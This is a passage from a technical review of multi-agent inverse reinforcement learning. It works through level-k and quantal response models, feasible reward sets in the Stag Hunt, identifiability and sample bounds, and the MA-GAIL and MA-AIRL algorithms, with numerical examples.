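| Level 2 | 1% | −1.5 |

Every row is consistent with how often she goes at this junction, but the rows differ in how much she wants to cross, and even in whether she wants to.

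Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, tried to infer drivers' intelligence levels along with their rewards. Level-0 drivers treat other cars as stationary objects. The method starts with a guess at the reward weights and computes how a driver of each level would act. It then works through each recorded interaction, starting with equal probabilities for the levels and updating them by Bayes' rule. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions more likely, averaging over the levels, and repeats.

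The first tests of the method used simulated agents in a Pac-Man maze and a merging task, with 30 interactions in each. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones, but the simulated agents followed the same level-k model that the method assumes, so these tests mainly checked that the algorithm worked.

The second test used real traffic at a forced merge, with 30 interactions for fitting and 15 for testing. Tian and colleagues compared their method with two others. The first method assumed that every driver reasons one step ahead. The second method labelled one driver the leader and the other the follower in advance, and had each respond to the other's recorded path.

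| Method | Correct predictions of who yields | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred levels | 93% | 10.86 |
| Everyone reasons one step | 73% | 17.38 |
| Fixed leader and follower | 60% | 24.02 |

The improvement is large, but the test set is small. The percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct predictions out of 15. Neither of the other methods was an equilibrium model, so the result does not show that level-k reasoning describes drivers better than QRE does.

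The inferred rewards also changed with the model. When the model inferred each driver's reasoning level, the merging driver appeared to balance safety, progress and comfort, while the driver already in the lane appeared to care mostly about progress and comfort. When the model assumed that everyone reasoned one step, both drivers appeared to care mostly about safety and comfort. Tian and colleagues find the first result plausible because drivers with right of way tend to leave safety to others. I agree that it is plausible, but nobody knows these drivers' true rewards.

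The method also learned only one set of weights for each position in the merge, so each set is a pooled reward. In the model, two drivers in the same position could differ only in their level of reasoning. If one was in more of a hurry, the method had to attribute the difference in their behaviour to reasoning or chance.

### When agents do not know each other's rewards

The drivers in Tian and colleagues' model can be wrong about how others reason, but they know what others want. People who have just met usually don't. Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023), in *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, let agents learn about each other's goals as they go. (Theory of mind is the psychologists' term for explaining others' behaviour by their beliefs and desires.)

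MIRL-ToM has two stages. The analyst first lists some reward functions that a teammate might have, called profiles. At each step, the method updates the probability of each profile by Bayes' rule, and these probabilities represent what one agent could have learned by watching the other. The method then runs maximum entropy IRL on each agent separately, simulating the teammate according to those probabilities.

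Wu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated agents, a medic and an explorer, who search a grid for victims and must evacuate each one together. Simulating the agents let them compare the learned rewards with the true ones. From 16 runs of 25 steps each, the method estimated the medic's weight on evacuating victims as 0.26 or 0.28, depending on the list of profiles, when the true weight was 0.63. It estimated the weight on waiting as 0.23 or 0.26, when the true weight was 0.03. The estimates were just as far off when the method had the explorer's true reward, so wrong beliefs about the explorer cannot explain these errors.

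The behaviour was much closer, as agents with the learned rewards carried out about 2.6 evacuations per run, compared with 2.9 for the originals. As with the driver by the river, a reward can reproduce behaviour without being correct.

The results also depend on the list of profiles. When the method assumed that each teammate had the opposite of its true goals, the weights never converged. For human teams, the analyst would have to guess a suitable list.

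*Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, by Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), shows how agents' mistaken beliefs about each other's goals can mislead an observer. Two drivers want to move into the same lane, but each is wrong about which lane the other wants. Both drive too cautiously and end up deadlocked. An observer who assumes that they know each other's goals might conclude that both want to stay where they are.

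Khan and colleagues instead estimate which lane each driver wants and which lane each thinks the other wants. (The "level-2" in the title refers to these beliefs about others' goals, not to level-k reasoning.) Each driver then plays a Nash equilibrium of the game they believe they are in, so a driver can optimise perfectly while being wrong about what the other wants.

In a simulated lane change, the method that modelled beliefs and one that assumed shared knowledge both began with the wrong target, near the middle of the road. Both found the right lane as the interaction continued, but only the first could explain the deadlock as a misunderstanding. It fully recovered only one of the two mistaken beliefs, because the other stopped affecting anyone's behaviour once the cars had separated, and the data then contained no further evidence about it.

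### Which model fits people best

The largest recent test is *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* by Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025). They collected 93,460 decisions in 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. Participants played 20 different games for small sums, with a new partner each time and no feedback. The study scored each model from 0%, no better than random guessing, to 100%, as good as a neural network trained on the same data.

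Nash equilibrium scored 22%, and level-1 reasoning with logit errors and risk aversion scored 82%. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues also reported results for quantal response equilibrium (QRE) in the study's 2024 preprint. Without risk aversion, QRE scored 76.5%, about the same as levels 1, 2 and 3 with logit errors, which scored 77.5%, 76.5% and 75%. Allowing for errors clearly matters in these games, but the data provide little evidence on whether players have correct beliefs about each other, as QRE assumes, or reason only a limited number of steps, as the level-k models assume.

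A level-2 model's score rose to 96% when a neural network set both the players' own β and the β they expected of their opponents separately for each game. People chose less reliably in more complicated games. In a follow-up with 500 new games, they also took longer over the more complicated ones and were less sure of their answers. This is a problem for any IRL method that uses the same β for every game, because the method would interpret confusion in a hard game as a weak preference.

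*Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, a 2025 experiment, separates the models more clearly. In a centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of the money or to pass, which increases the total. In every version of the experiment, a cognitive hierarchy model with logit errors fitted better than both the same model without errors and a version of QRE for games with turns. Both mistaken beliefs and unreliable choices therefore seem to matter in this game.

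Both studies are limited as guides to IRL because the researchers set the payoffs and tested which model predicted the choices, whereas IRL has to infer the payoffs. Two models can predict equally well when the payoffs are known but imply different rewards when they are unknown, as in the junction example. The participants in the larger study also had no chance to learn how others behave. Experienced drivers have had that chance, so it may be more reasonable to assume that they have correct beliefs about what other drivers will do.

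Traffic data could help to settle this, but according to *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026), researchers who model driving generally choose the form of the game in advance and use data to set its parameters or check its predictions. For example, *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026) uses QRE to predict when drivers on German motorways will cut in front of another car. Up to 51% of the cut-ins that the learned models predicted happened, compared with 4.4% for an earlier QRE model with a reward based on physics. Overall accuracy was just over 75%, lower than the 78.5% or so achieved by always predicting that the driver would stay in lane.

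In three of Song's four learned models, the value of cutting in does not depend on whether the other car yields, so each reduces to an ordinary logit model of one driver's choice. The comparison is good evidence for learning drivers' rewards from data, but it does not test whether drivers anticipate each other as quantal response equilibrium (QRE) assumes.

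## Which rewards fit an observed equilibrium

Even if an observer knows a group of agents' policies exactly and which model of choice they follow, many different rewards would still explain their behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025) characterised these rewards in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In a game, the feasible reward set contains every combination of rewards, one for each agent, under which the observed policies form an equilibrium.

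### What a Nash equilibrium rules out

The simplest case is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. The rewards that fit it have the form

rᵢ(s, a) = Vᵢ(s) − γE[Vᵢ(s′)] − Aᵢ(s, a),

where a is the joint action and Vᵢ can be any function, as in the single-agent case. The term Aᵢ is what agent i loses when the agents play a instead of their usual actions. It is zero when they all do what the observer saw them do. When agent i alone does something else, it can be any number from zero upwards. When another agent departs, Aᵢ can be any number at all, positive or negative, because the equilibrium never puts agent i in that position. (Freihaut and Ramponi's printed formula sets Aᵢ to zero in this last case, which would exclude the true payoffs of their own main example. The example itself correctly leaves them free.)

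That example is the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt stag or hare. In Freihaut and Ramponi's version, each gets 3 if both hunt stag, 1 if both hunt hare and 0 if they choose differently. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare.

Suppose the observer sees both hunters go after stag every day. It follows that neither would gain by switching to hare while the other hunts stag. This gives one comparison per hunter and no information about the payoffs when the other hunter goes after hare. The table shows the true payoffs and two alternatives from the paper that fit the observations equally well.

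| Payoff to a hunter when | True game | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt stag | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| She hunts stag, the other hare | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| She hunts hare, the other stag | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Both hunt hare | 1 | −1 | −10 |

Under the first alternative, stag is the better choice whatever the other hunter does, so both hunting hare is no longer an equilibrium. The second alternative resembles the junction in that it is a disaster if both hunters choose hare, and it adds two equilibria in which one hunts stag and the other hare. The true game differs from both alternatives in what one hunter should do if something makes the other switch to hare. She should follow in the true game but stay with stag in the alternatives.

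Freihaut and Ramponi consider this worse than the ambiguity in single-agent IRL. A constant reward fits any behaviour in the single-agent case too, but all optimal policies for a given reward have the same value, whereas equilibria of the same game can have very different values. In the Stag Hunt, one equilibrium has a value of 3 for each hunter and another has a value of 1.

Freihaut and Ramponi consider keeping only the rewards that fit every equilibrium of the true game. This would help a great deal in the Stag Hunt. The equilibrium in which both hunt hare would show that hare is at least as good as stag when the other hunter chooses hare. The third equilibrium, in which each hunts stag a quarter of the time, would show that the advantage of matching a stag hunter is three times that of matching a hare hunter. But hunters who have settled on stag provide no data about the other two equilibria.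 Freihaut and Ramponi also point out that computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general.

### What mistakes add

Under quantal response equilibrium (QRE), agents take every action some of the time, and how often they take a worse action shows how much worse it is. Freihaut and Ramponi illustrate this with two hunters who have the true payoffs but differ in reliability (β). The first, with a β of 0.5, hunts stag 78% of the time, and the second, with a β of 1, does so 89% of the time.

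Let x be the advantage of stag over hare when the other hunter chooses stag, and y the advantage of hare over stag when the other chooses hare. For each hunter, the expected advantage of stag must equal the log odds of choosing it, divided by β. If both hunters have the same payoffs, this gives two equations:

0.89x − 0.11y = 2.58

0.78x − 0.22y = 2.14

The right-hand sides come from unrounded frequencies. Doubling the first equation and subtracting the second gives x ≈ 3, and then y ≈ 1, which are the true values. Freihaut and Ramponi's text is missing a minus sign at this step. It also defines 0.5 and 1 as divisors of the payoffs, but the example works only if they are multipliers, like β. If they were divisors, the same frequencies would give x ≈ −0.8 and y ≈ −12.

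The observer still can't recover the four payoffs, only these two differences, and only by assuming that the hunters have identical payoffs. Without that assumption, each hunter provides one equation with two unknowns. The first hunter's 78% is also consistent with x = 2.78 and y = −1, which make hunting stag better whatever the other hunter does. So QRE excludes the exact numbers in the first alternative, but a game of the same kind still fits.

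The hunters must also differ in reliability. If they had the same β and hunted stag equally often, the two equations would be identical, and the observer would have only one equation for two unknowns.

### Rewards averaged over other agents' actions

The same limit applies to games with many states. For two agents with policies μ and ν, the first agent's reward must satisfy

Σ ν(b | s) r(s, a, b) = (1/β) ln μ(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)],

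where the sum runs over the second agent's actions b, and the expectation also averages over them. The right-hand side is the formula that Cao and colleagues found for a single agent. The left-hand side is no longer the reward for an action but its average over what the other agent does. The single-agent theory therefore still applies, but can identify only the averaged reward.

In a game with one state, two players and three actions each, an observed equilibrium leaves much of the rewards undetermined. Each player's policy has two free numbers, since the three probabilities sum to 1, so the observer has four. Each player's reward has a value for each of the nine joint actions, which makes 18 unknowns. (Freihaut and Ramponi's formula gives 81 because it squares nine instead of doubling it, but their conclusion still holds.) Some of the 18 don't affect behaviour. For example, a player who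 gets an extra 5 whenever the opponent picks a particular action has no reason to act differently. Removing these leaves 12 unknowns, but the observer still has only four equations. With five players, the observer would have ten policy numbers for 1,215 rewards.

The observer can therefore choose the first agent's rewards freely for all but one of the second agent's actions, and then solve for the rewards for the remaining action. This requires dividing by that action's probability, which magnifies errors if the action is rare. The second hunter chooses hare 11% of the time, so an error of 0.05 in the first hunter's average reward for stag becomes an error of about 0.45 in the first hunter's reward for hunting stag while the second hunts hare.

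With this much freedom, some combination of rewards fits any policies that give every action a positive probability, so behaviour in a single game can't show whether the agents follow QRE. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2006), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that even when the payoffs are known, QRE can explain any behaviour in any one-shot game unless the modeller restricts the errors further. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, replied that the usual restriction, independent and identically distributed errors, is enough to make the model testable. With two actions, for example, a player can't choose the worse one more than half the time. IRL can't use this test because nobody knows in advance which action is worse.

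More data from the same agents in the same game would not help either, but data on how they behave with different partners would, as it did for the driver at her second junction. In general, the observer needs at least as many different opponents' policies as the opponent has actions. (Regrouping the agents can provide this variation.)

Researchers still consider the problem unsolved without such variation or further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues (October 2026) cite Freihaut and Ramponi's result and pursue the weaker goal of finding a reward that makes the recorded actions more likely than the alternatives, given what each agent expects the others to do. Their rewards also depend only on the state the agents reach. This restriction excludes no rewards in a game like the Stag Hunt if the state records what both players did.

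### Is the equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi's second reason for turning to QRE was their claim that it leaves only one equilibrium, which would remove the problem of several equilibria in one game. However, the Stag Hunt is a counterexample to that claim.

Let both hunters have the true payoffs and a β of 5. If the other hunter chooses stag with probability p, stag is worth 3p and hare 1 − p, a gap of 4p − 1. In equilibrium, the logit response to this gap must be p again:

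p = 1 / (1 + exp(−5(4p − 1)))

This equation has three solutions, at which the hunters choose stag about 0.8%, 17% and 100% of the time. At 17.1%, for example, the gap is −0.316. Multiplying by 5 gives −1.58, from which the logit rule gives 17.1% again. There are no further equilibria in which the hunters choose stag at different rates. If their rates differed, the hunter with the lower rate would face the partner more likely to choose stag, and the logit rule would then give that hunter the higher rate, a contradiction. Goeree and colleagues, who give the general form of this equation, show that a solution always exists but warn that it may not be unique.

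Freihaut and Ramponi base their claim on a theorem in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition* (Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2021), but that theorem covers a much narrower class of games. The agents play two-player games with their neighbours in a network, and their payoffs must always sum to zero once each agent's is multiplied by a fixed positive weight. If every agent also makes some errors, there is exactly one QRE, and agents who learn by a standard rule converge to it from any starting point that gives every action some chance. The hunters' payoffs rise and fall together, so the theorem does not apply to them. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (2025) similarly finds that agents converge to a unique QRE in weighted zero-sum games, but only to a connected set of equilibria in weighted potential games, a class that includes this Stag Hunt.

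McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) proved the original uniqueness result for general games in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*. They showed that in almost every game, the logit version of QRE selects a single Nash equilibrium in the limit as errors vanish. A continuous path of equilibria leads from β = 0 to the selected one. In the Stag Hunt, the path starts with each hunter choosing stag 50% of the time and leads to both choosing stag.

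Other equilibria can exist outside this path. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain that in almost every game the number of equilibria at a given β is odd, and that each additional path connects two Nash equilibria. The Stag Hunt has one such path, which connects the equilibrium where both hunt hare to the one where each hunts stag a quarter of the time. The equilibria at 0.8% and 17% lie on it, and they exist only when β is above about 3.6. In any game, the equilibrium is unique when β is low enough, because people then respond only weakly to each other. Freihaut and Ramponi's example uses β values of 0.5 and 1, which are low enough for the equilibrium to be unique.

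According to *On the smooth unfolding of bifurcations in quantal-response equilibria* (2023), some games with one Nash equilibrium, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, have several logit equilibria at intermediate values of β. An observer who finds only one Nash equilibrium therefore can't assume there is only one logit equilibrium.

Much of the theory still holds when the equilibrium isn't unique. The equation for the averaged reward holds at every QRE, so it doesn't matter which one the agents have reached, provided that they all stay there. Bland and Turocy call this estimation method the "empirical payoff approach". The analyst uses the observed frequencies as each player's beliefs and never solves for an equilibrium. They warn that this reduces the game to separate decision problems. When the payoffs are known and only β is estimated, the estimates differ systematically from those of a fit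 that requires the predicted policies to be an equilibrium, and the difference can be stark in games whose equilibria involve randomising.

Uniqueness matters when the data come from several groups. Suppose half the pairs of hunters are at the 0.8% equilibrium and half at the 100% one. Together they choose stag about 50% of the time. An observer who assumes a single equilibrium would conclude that x and y are about equal, when x is three times y. Looking at the pairs separately would reveal the mistake, since partners almost always choose the same animal. Uniqueness also matters for prediction, because knowing the hunters' rewards and β exactly isn't enough to predict whether a new pair will hunt stag nearly always or almost never.

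When the hunters choose stag very reliably, the observer learns little more than the Nash analysis showed. At the 100% equilibrium, each hunter actually chooses hare about once in three million hunts, so no realistic record would contain such a choice. The observer learns only that stag is much better when the other hunts stag.

### Assumptions that restore identification

Most methods for identifying rewards from a single equilibrium restrict what the rewards can be. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that the successes of multi-agent IRL have been in fully cooperative and zero-sum settings, where the reward structure is already tightly constrained.

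Freihaut and Ramponi consider separable rewards, which are the sum of a part that depends on one agent's action and a part that depends on the other's. In a one-shot game, the part that depends on the other agent's action adds the same amount to the reward for each of the first agent's actions, so the first agent's choice frequencies determine the rewards for its own actions up to a constant. If the game is also zero-sum, so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, the second agent's choices determine the remaining part in the same way. With several states, the equations also include future values, and Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that the conditions for identifying the rewards become similar to those for a single agent.

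Separability is a strong assumption, and it excludes many of the situations where people most need to anticipate each other. The driver's rewards at the junction don't satisfy it, because the harm in a collision comes from the combination of actions. The rewards in the Stag Hunt don't satisfy it either.

Assuming that payoffs are zero-sum, but not separable, is not enough to determine them from an equilibrium. With three actions per player, the zero-sum assumption reduces the number of unknown payoffs from 18 to nine, but there are still only four equations. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also assume that the payoff is a weighted sum of d known features, as in single-agent IRL. If the players have m and n actions, their choice frequencies give m + n − 2 linear equations for the d weights. The weights are identifiable if and only if the matrix of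 these equations has rank d.

For example, a thief chooses one of two houses while a guard watches one of them. If the thief picks the unguarded house, he gains its value and the guard loses the same amount; otherwise both get 0. Suppose β is 1 for both, the thief goes to the first house 51% of the time and the guard watches it 74% of the time. Writing v₁ and v₂ for the values of the houses, the thief's choices give

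0.26v₁ − 0.74v₂ = ln(0.51/0.49) ≈ 0.04,

and the guard's choices give

0.51v₁ − 0.49v₂ = ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05.

The solution is v₁ ≈ 3 and v₂ ≈ 1. The thief's nearly even split between the houses would be puzzling by itself, since one is worth three times as much as the other. The guard's behaviour provides the missing equation because she loses what he gains. If the game weren't zero-sum, her choices would provide no information about his rewards beyond showing the strategy he faces.

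The rank condition can fail even when there are enough equations. If the houses are equally valuable, both players choose each house half the time, and both equations reduce to v₁ = v₂. The observer can't tell whether the houses are each worth 1 or 100, however much data they collect. The condition also fails if the observer adds a third unknown, such as a penalty for being caught, because there are only two equations. For such cases, Liao and colleagues construct a confidence set that, with high probability, contains every feasible set of weights, given a limit on the size of the weights. With more data, the confidence set shrinks to the true feasible set, which still contains many rewards.

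Liao and colleagues extend the method to Markov games. They first use the choice frequencies in each state to estimate the value of each joint action, then subtract the expected value of what follows to get the immediate reward. This can make identification easier, because every state adds equations for the same weights. The observer must also estimate the transition probabilities and choose features that can represent both the rewards and the long-run values.

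### Estimating rationality as well

So far the observer has known β. Usually β is unknown, and the equations determine only the product of β and the reward, as they did for the driver's two roads. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates both in zero-sum games by requiring the vector of reward weights to have length 1, which fixes the overall size of the reward. Ordinary least squares estimates β times this vector, so the length of the fitted vector is the estimate of β and its direction gives the weights.

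For the thief and the guard, the fitted vector is (3, 1), which has a length of 3.16, so the method would give a β of 3.16 and values of 0.95 and 0.32. If the houses are really worth 3 and 1, then β and the values are wrong, but the ratio between the values is right. Virk and colleagues prove that the method identifies β and the values if and only if the assumed length is correct, the rank condition holds and the players don't all choose uniformly at random. Its errors shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. In simulations, they varied the ratio of assumed to true length from 0.1 to 10, and the error in the vector's direction stayed low.

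The normalisation is a choice of units, so it provides no evidence about how much the game matters to the players. The model also gives both players the same β. Suppose the guard has a β of 2 and the thief a β of 1. The thief then goes to the first house about 44% of the time, and the guard watches it about 82% of the time. An observer who assumes a common β would infer that the first house is worth 3.5 times as much as the second, when it is actually worth 3 times as much. Assuming the wrong ratio between the players' βs can therefore change the relative values in a reward inferred from both players, as well as its scale.

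### Measuring success and counting samples

An observer can use an inferred reward to compute policies and then measure how good they are. With one agent, the usual measure is how much less return the learned policy gets than the demonstrator's. In a game, this would penalise a learner for finding a different equilibrium. If the demonstrators hunt stag and the learned policies lead both hunters to hunt hare, each gets 1 instead of 3, but neither would gain by switching alone.

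Freihaut and Ramponi therefore use the Nash imitation gap, which is the most that any agent could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep to the learned ones:

gap = maxᵢ [ maxπ Vᵢ(π, π̂₋ᵢ) − Vᵢ(π̂) ]

Here π̂ is the learned joint policy, π is any policy that agent i could switch to, and the values are calculated from the true rewards. If both hunters choose hare, the gap is 0. If one chooses stag and the other hare, the hare hunter could gain 3 by switching, so the gap is 3. The second alternative in the table allows this outcome as an equilibrium, although it fits the original observations perfectly.

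A gap of 0 doesn't show that the inferred reward is right, or even that the agents have reached the demonstrators' equilibrium. Calculating the gap requires the true rewards, so researchers can use it in proofs and simulations but not directly on human data. For QRE, the value must include the bonus for randomising. Without it, the two hunters who choose stag 78% and 89% of the time would have a gap of 0.56 even if the observer reproduced their behaviour exactly, because the first hunter could gain that much by always choosing stag.

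Freihaut and Ramponi also give the first bounds on how much data multi-agent IRL needs. Their target is to recover the feasible set to within a gap of ε in both directions: every truly feasible reward must have a close counterpart in the estimated set, and every reward in the estimated set must have a close counterpart among the feasible ones. The second condition stops a method from succeeding by simply returning every possible reward. For a Nash equilibrium without randomising, and ignoring logarithmic factors, a sufficient number of samples grows in proportion to

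γ²R² |S| (|A₁| × |A₂| × … × |Aₙ|) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

where R is the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states and |Aᵢ| the number of actions of agent i.

The product of the action counts grows exponentially with the number of agents. With three actions each, two agents have 9 joint actions and ten agents have 59,049. Halving ε multiplies the bound by four, and raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies it by about 12,000. For QRE with two agents, the bound is also divided by the fourth power of the smallest probability either agent gives to any action. This multiplies the bound by about 6,800 if that probability is 11%, and by roughly 250 million if it is 0.8%.

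These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far less data. Freihaut and Ramponi note that learning a Nash equilibrium is also exponentially hard in the worst case. A more serious limitation is that the bounds assume a generative model, which lets the observer try any joint action in any state and see what happens next. To study drivers at a junction this way, the observer would have to stage collisions. Even unlimited samples would only reveal the exact feasible set, not which of its rewards the agents have.

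Liao and colleagues give much more favourable bounds for one-shot zero-sum games. Their method needs only records of equilibrium play, and when the rank condition holds, the total squared error in the payoffs falls in proportion to (m² + n²)/N, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Ten times as many actions for each player would therefore require about a hundred times as much data for the same total error.

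## Algorithms that estimate each agent's reward

Freihaut and Ramponi showed that many rewards can fit the same observed equilibrium, so an algorithm that returns a single reward for each agent has to choose among them. It also has to work from a limited number of recordings, often in environments with too many states to list. Since 2010, algorithms have become much better at reproducing agents' behaviour, but there is less evidence that they recover each agent's reward.

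### From linear programs to imitation

In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues applied IRL to four simulated traffic signals at neighbouring junctions. Each signal gave a green light to one of four streams of traffic, and its state recorded whether each stream was light, medium or heavy. That gives 81 states per signal but about 43 million for all four together, so the researchers fitted each signal separately.

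The input was about 15,000 recorded steps per signal, which were also used to estimate the transition probabilities. For each signal, solving a linear program then gave the reward function that maximised the total margin by which the recorded action beat the second-best one, minus a penalty for large rewards. A central controller maximised the sum of these reward functions.

A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the program's constraints, since it makes every action optimal. The reward the program finds therefore depends heavily on the penalty. Natarajan and colleagues tried three penalties on the same behaviour and got three different rewards. One was zero in most states, another was spread smoothly over them, and the third had sharp contrasts.

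The controller kept traffic at the junctions nearly constant, while traffic built up under the original signals. Natarajan and colleagues concluded that the method had learned the correct reward. However, the original signals followed hand-written rules, such as giving priority to heavy traffic near the motorway, so there was no true reward to compare with the learned one.

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Song, Ren and colleagues, 2018) replaced the linear program with neural networks. Its method, MA-GAIL, trains a policy and a discriminator for each agent. The discriminator estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrations rather than the learned policy. The policy receives a higher reward for actions that look like demonstrations, and training alternates between the two networks. The method requires a simulator because the learned policies have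 to generate new behaviour for the discriminators to classify.

The driver at the junction goes 17% of the time. Suppose the learned policy starts by going 50% of the time. The best possible discriminator then gives a 25% probability that a "go" came from her (0.17/(0.17 + 0.50)) and a 62% probability that a "yield" did, so the policy learns to yield more often. Once the policy also goes 17% of the time, the discriminator gives 50% for both actions, and the reward based on its output no longer shows which one she prefers.

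MA-GAIL is good at imitation. In a task where one agent had to tell another which landmark to visit, MA-GAIL matched the experts with 200 demonstrations when it assumed a shared reward, while behavioural cloning fell short even with 400. In another task, two-legged walkers carried a plank over ground that was bumpier than in the demonstrations. Walkers trained by behavioural cloning failed 39.8% of the time, compared with 26.2% for those trained by MA-GAIL. However, MA-GAIL's training produces policies without recovering usable rewards.

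### MA-AIRL

A year later, Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, redesigned the discriminator so that the reward can be recovered from it after training. Their method, MA-AIRL, also takes joint demonstrations and a simulator, but returns both a reward and a policy for each agent.

To fit rewards by likelihood, Yu and colleagues needed the probability of each joint action under any given rewards. Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) defines these probabilities only indirectly, as policies that solve a set of equations. They therefore proposed the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE), which defines them through a process instead.

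Suppose the two stag hunters take turns revising their plans before setting out. At each turn, a hunter looks at what the other currently plans and chooses again by the logit choice rule. After many turns, the probabilities of the four possible pairs of plans settle into a fixed distribution, which is the LSBRE. In a Markov game, the same process runs in every state, working backwards from the last time step, with long-run values in place of immediate payoffs.

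With the true payoffs of the Stag Hunt and β at 1 for both hunters, the two equilibria give different predictions:

| | Both hunt stag | One hunts each | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | 88% | 11% | 0.4% |
| LSBRE | 81% | 8% | 11% |

Under QRE, each hunter independently chooses stag 94% of the time. Under LSBRE their choices are correlated, because each has seen the other's plan.

This makes the payoffs easier to identify. When the other hunter chooses stag, a hunter chooses stag about 20 times as often as hare. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, which is the true advantage of stag. When the other chooses hare, the same calculation gives hare an advantage of 1, which is also correct. Under QRE, finding both numbers required two hunters with the same payoffs but different reliability.

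The gain depends on the hunters seeing each other's plans. If they choose independently, each picks stag 94% of the time whatever the other does. An observer who assumes LSBRE would then infer that stag is better by about 2.8 whether the other hunter chooses stag or hare, but hare is better when the other hunter chooses hare.

There is also only one LSBRE for given rewards, a finite β and a fixed order of turns, but the hunters have three quantal response equilibria when β is 5. In one of the three, the pair has settled into hunting hare. LSBRE cannot describe such a pair, because under LSBRE with the same β, both hunters hunt hare only about once in 22,000 hunts.

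### Splitting the fit

The LSBRE probability of a joint action generally has no formula, because it is the end point of a long random process. Yu and colleagues replace it with a pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together the probability of each agent's action given what the others did:

P(a₁ | a₋₁, s) × P(a₂ | a₋₂, s) × … × P(aₙ | a₋ₙ, s)

Each factor follows the logit choice rule and depends on only one agent's reward, so the method can fit each agent's reward separately, taking the other agents' recorded actions as given. Yu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this gives the same rewards as maximising the full likelihood.

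Their proof assumes that an agent's choices in the data, given what the others did, follow its own logit rule. This is true when the agents share a reward, as the hunters do, but it can fail badly when their interests conflict. Suppose the thief and the guard both have a β of 1, the houses are worth 3 and 1, and the guard always revises her plan last. When she is at the first house, the thief is there too about 80% of the time, because she has followed him. Under his logit rule, he would be there only 27% of the time. Someone who fitted his reward to these data would conclude that he likes being caught.

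Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' logit rules may not be consistent with any single joint distribution. They cite work showing that the inconsistency is small when the rules are learned from a large dataset. But here the rules come from the rewards, and the inconsistency is large however much data there is.

### The discriminator and the shaping term

Even the separate fits require a sum over every possible trajectory, which is out of reach in a large environment. MA-AIRL estimates it from trajectories that the learned policies generate, using a discriminator of the form

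D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q).

Here q is the probability of the action under the agent's learned policy, and f is a number the network learns. The policy's training reward is ln D − ln(1 − D), which simplifies to f − ln q. Maximising this reward favours actions with high f while keeping behaviour random, as in maximum entropy IRL.

When the learned policy matches the demonstrations, D is 1/2 everywhere, as in MA-GAIL. D is 1/2 only if exp(f) equals q, so f then equals the logarithm of the action's probability. For the driver, f is ln 0.17, or −1.77, for going and ln 0.83, or −0.19, for yielding. The difference is about −1.6, which is her value for going relative to yielding when β is 1.

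That −1.6 is an average over what the other car does, so it does not separate her rewards for a clear crossing and a collision. In theory, LSBRE would separate the two, because it conditions each agent's choice on the others' actions. But in the published algorithm, q depends on the state alone, and the discriminator receives only the agent's own action. In a one-shot game, it therefore learns the averaged reward, as under QRE.

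In longer tasks, f also mixes the immediate reward with the value of what follows. MA-AIRL tries to separate them by writing

f = g(s, aᵢ) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g and h are two networks. The last two terms have the form of potential shaping. The hope is that h absorbs the long-run values and leaves the reward in g, and for a single agent this works up to a constant under suitable assumptions.

The two-state example shows why the assumptions matter. The person there is indifferent to everything, so f should be the same for every action. But if h is −5 in s₂ and 0 in s₁, g can still contain the spurious bonus of 4.5 for moving to s₂, along with the later penalties. The h terms cancel them in f, so the mistake cannot be detected from the demonstrations. This could not happen if g depended only on the state. "Stay" and "move" have the same f in s₁, so h would have to be equal in the two states,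 and then g would be too. MA-AIRL lets g depend on the action, and only a mild penalty on the size of the network's parameters favours one solution over another.

### How well MA-AIRL did

Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simulated particles moving around a plane. They trained experts on known rewards, recorded 200 episodes of 50 steps and then hid the rewards from the algorithms. In cooperative navigation, three agents had to cover three landmarks. MA-AIRL's agents earned a return of −47.5, compared with −52.8 for MA-GAIL, −43.2 for the experts and −391.3 for agents acting at random. MA-AIRL therefore closed 99% of the gap between random and expert returns, and MA-GAIL closed 97%. In the communication task, both methods' returns were within 0.1 of the experts'.

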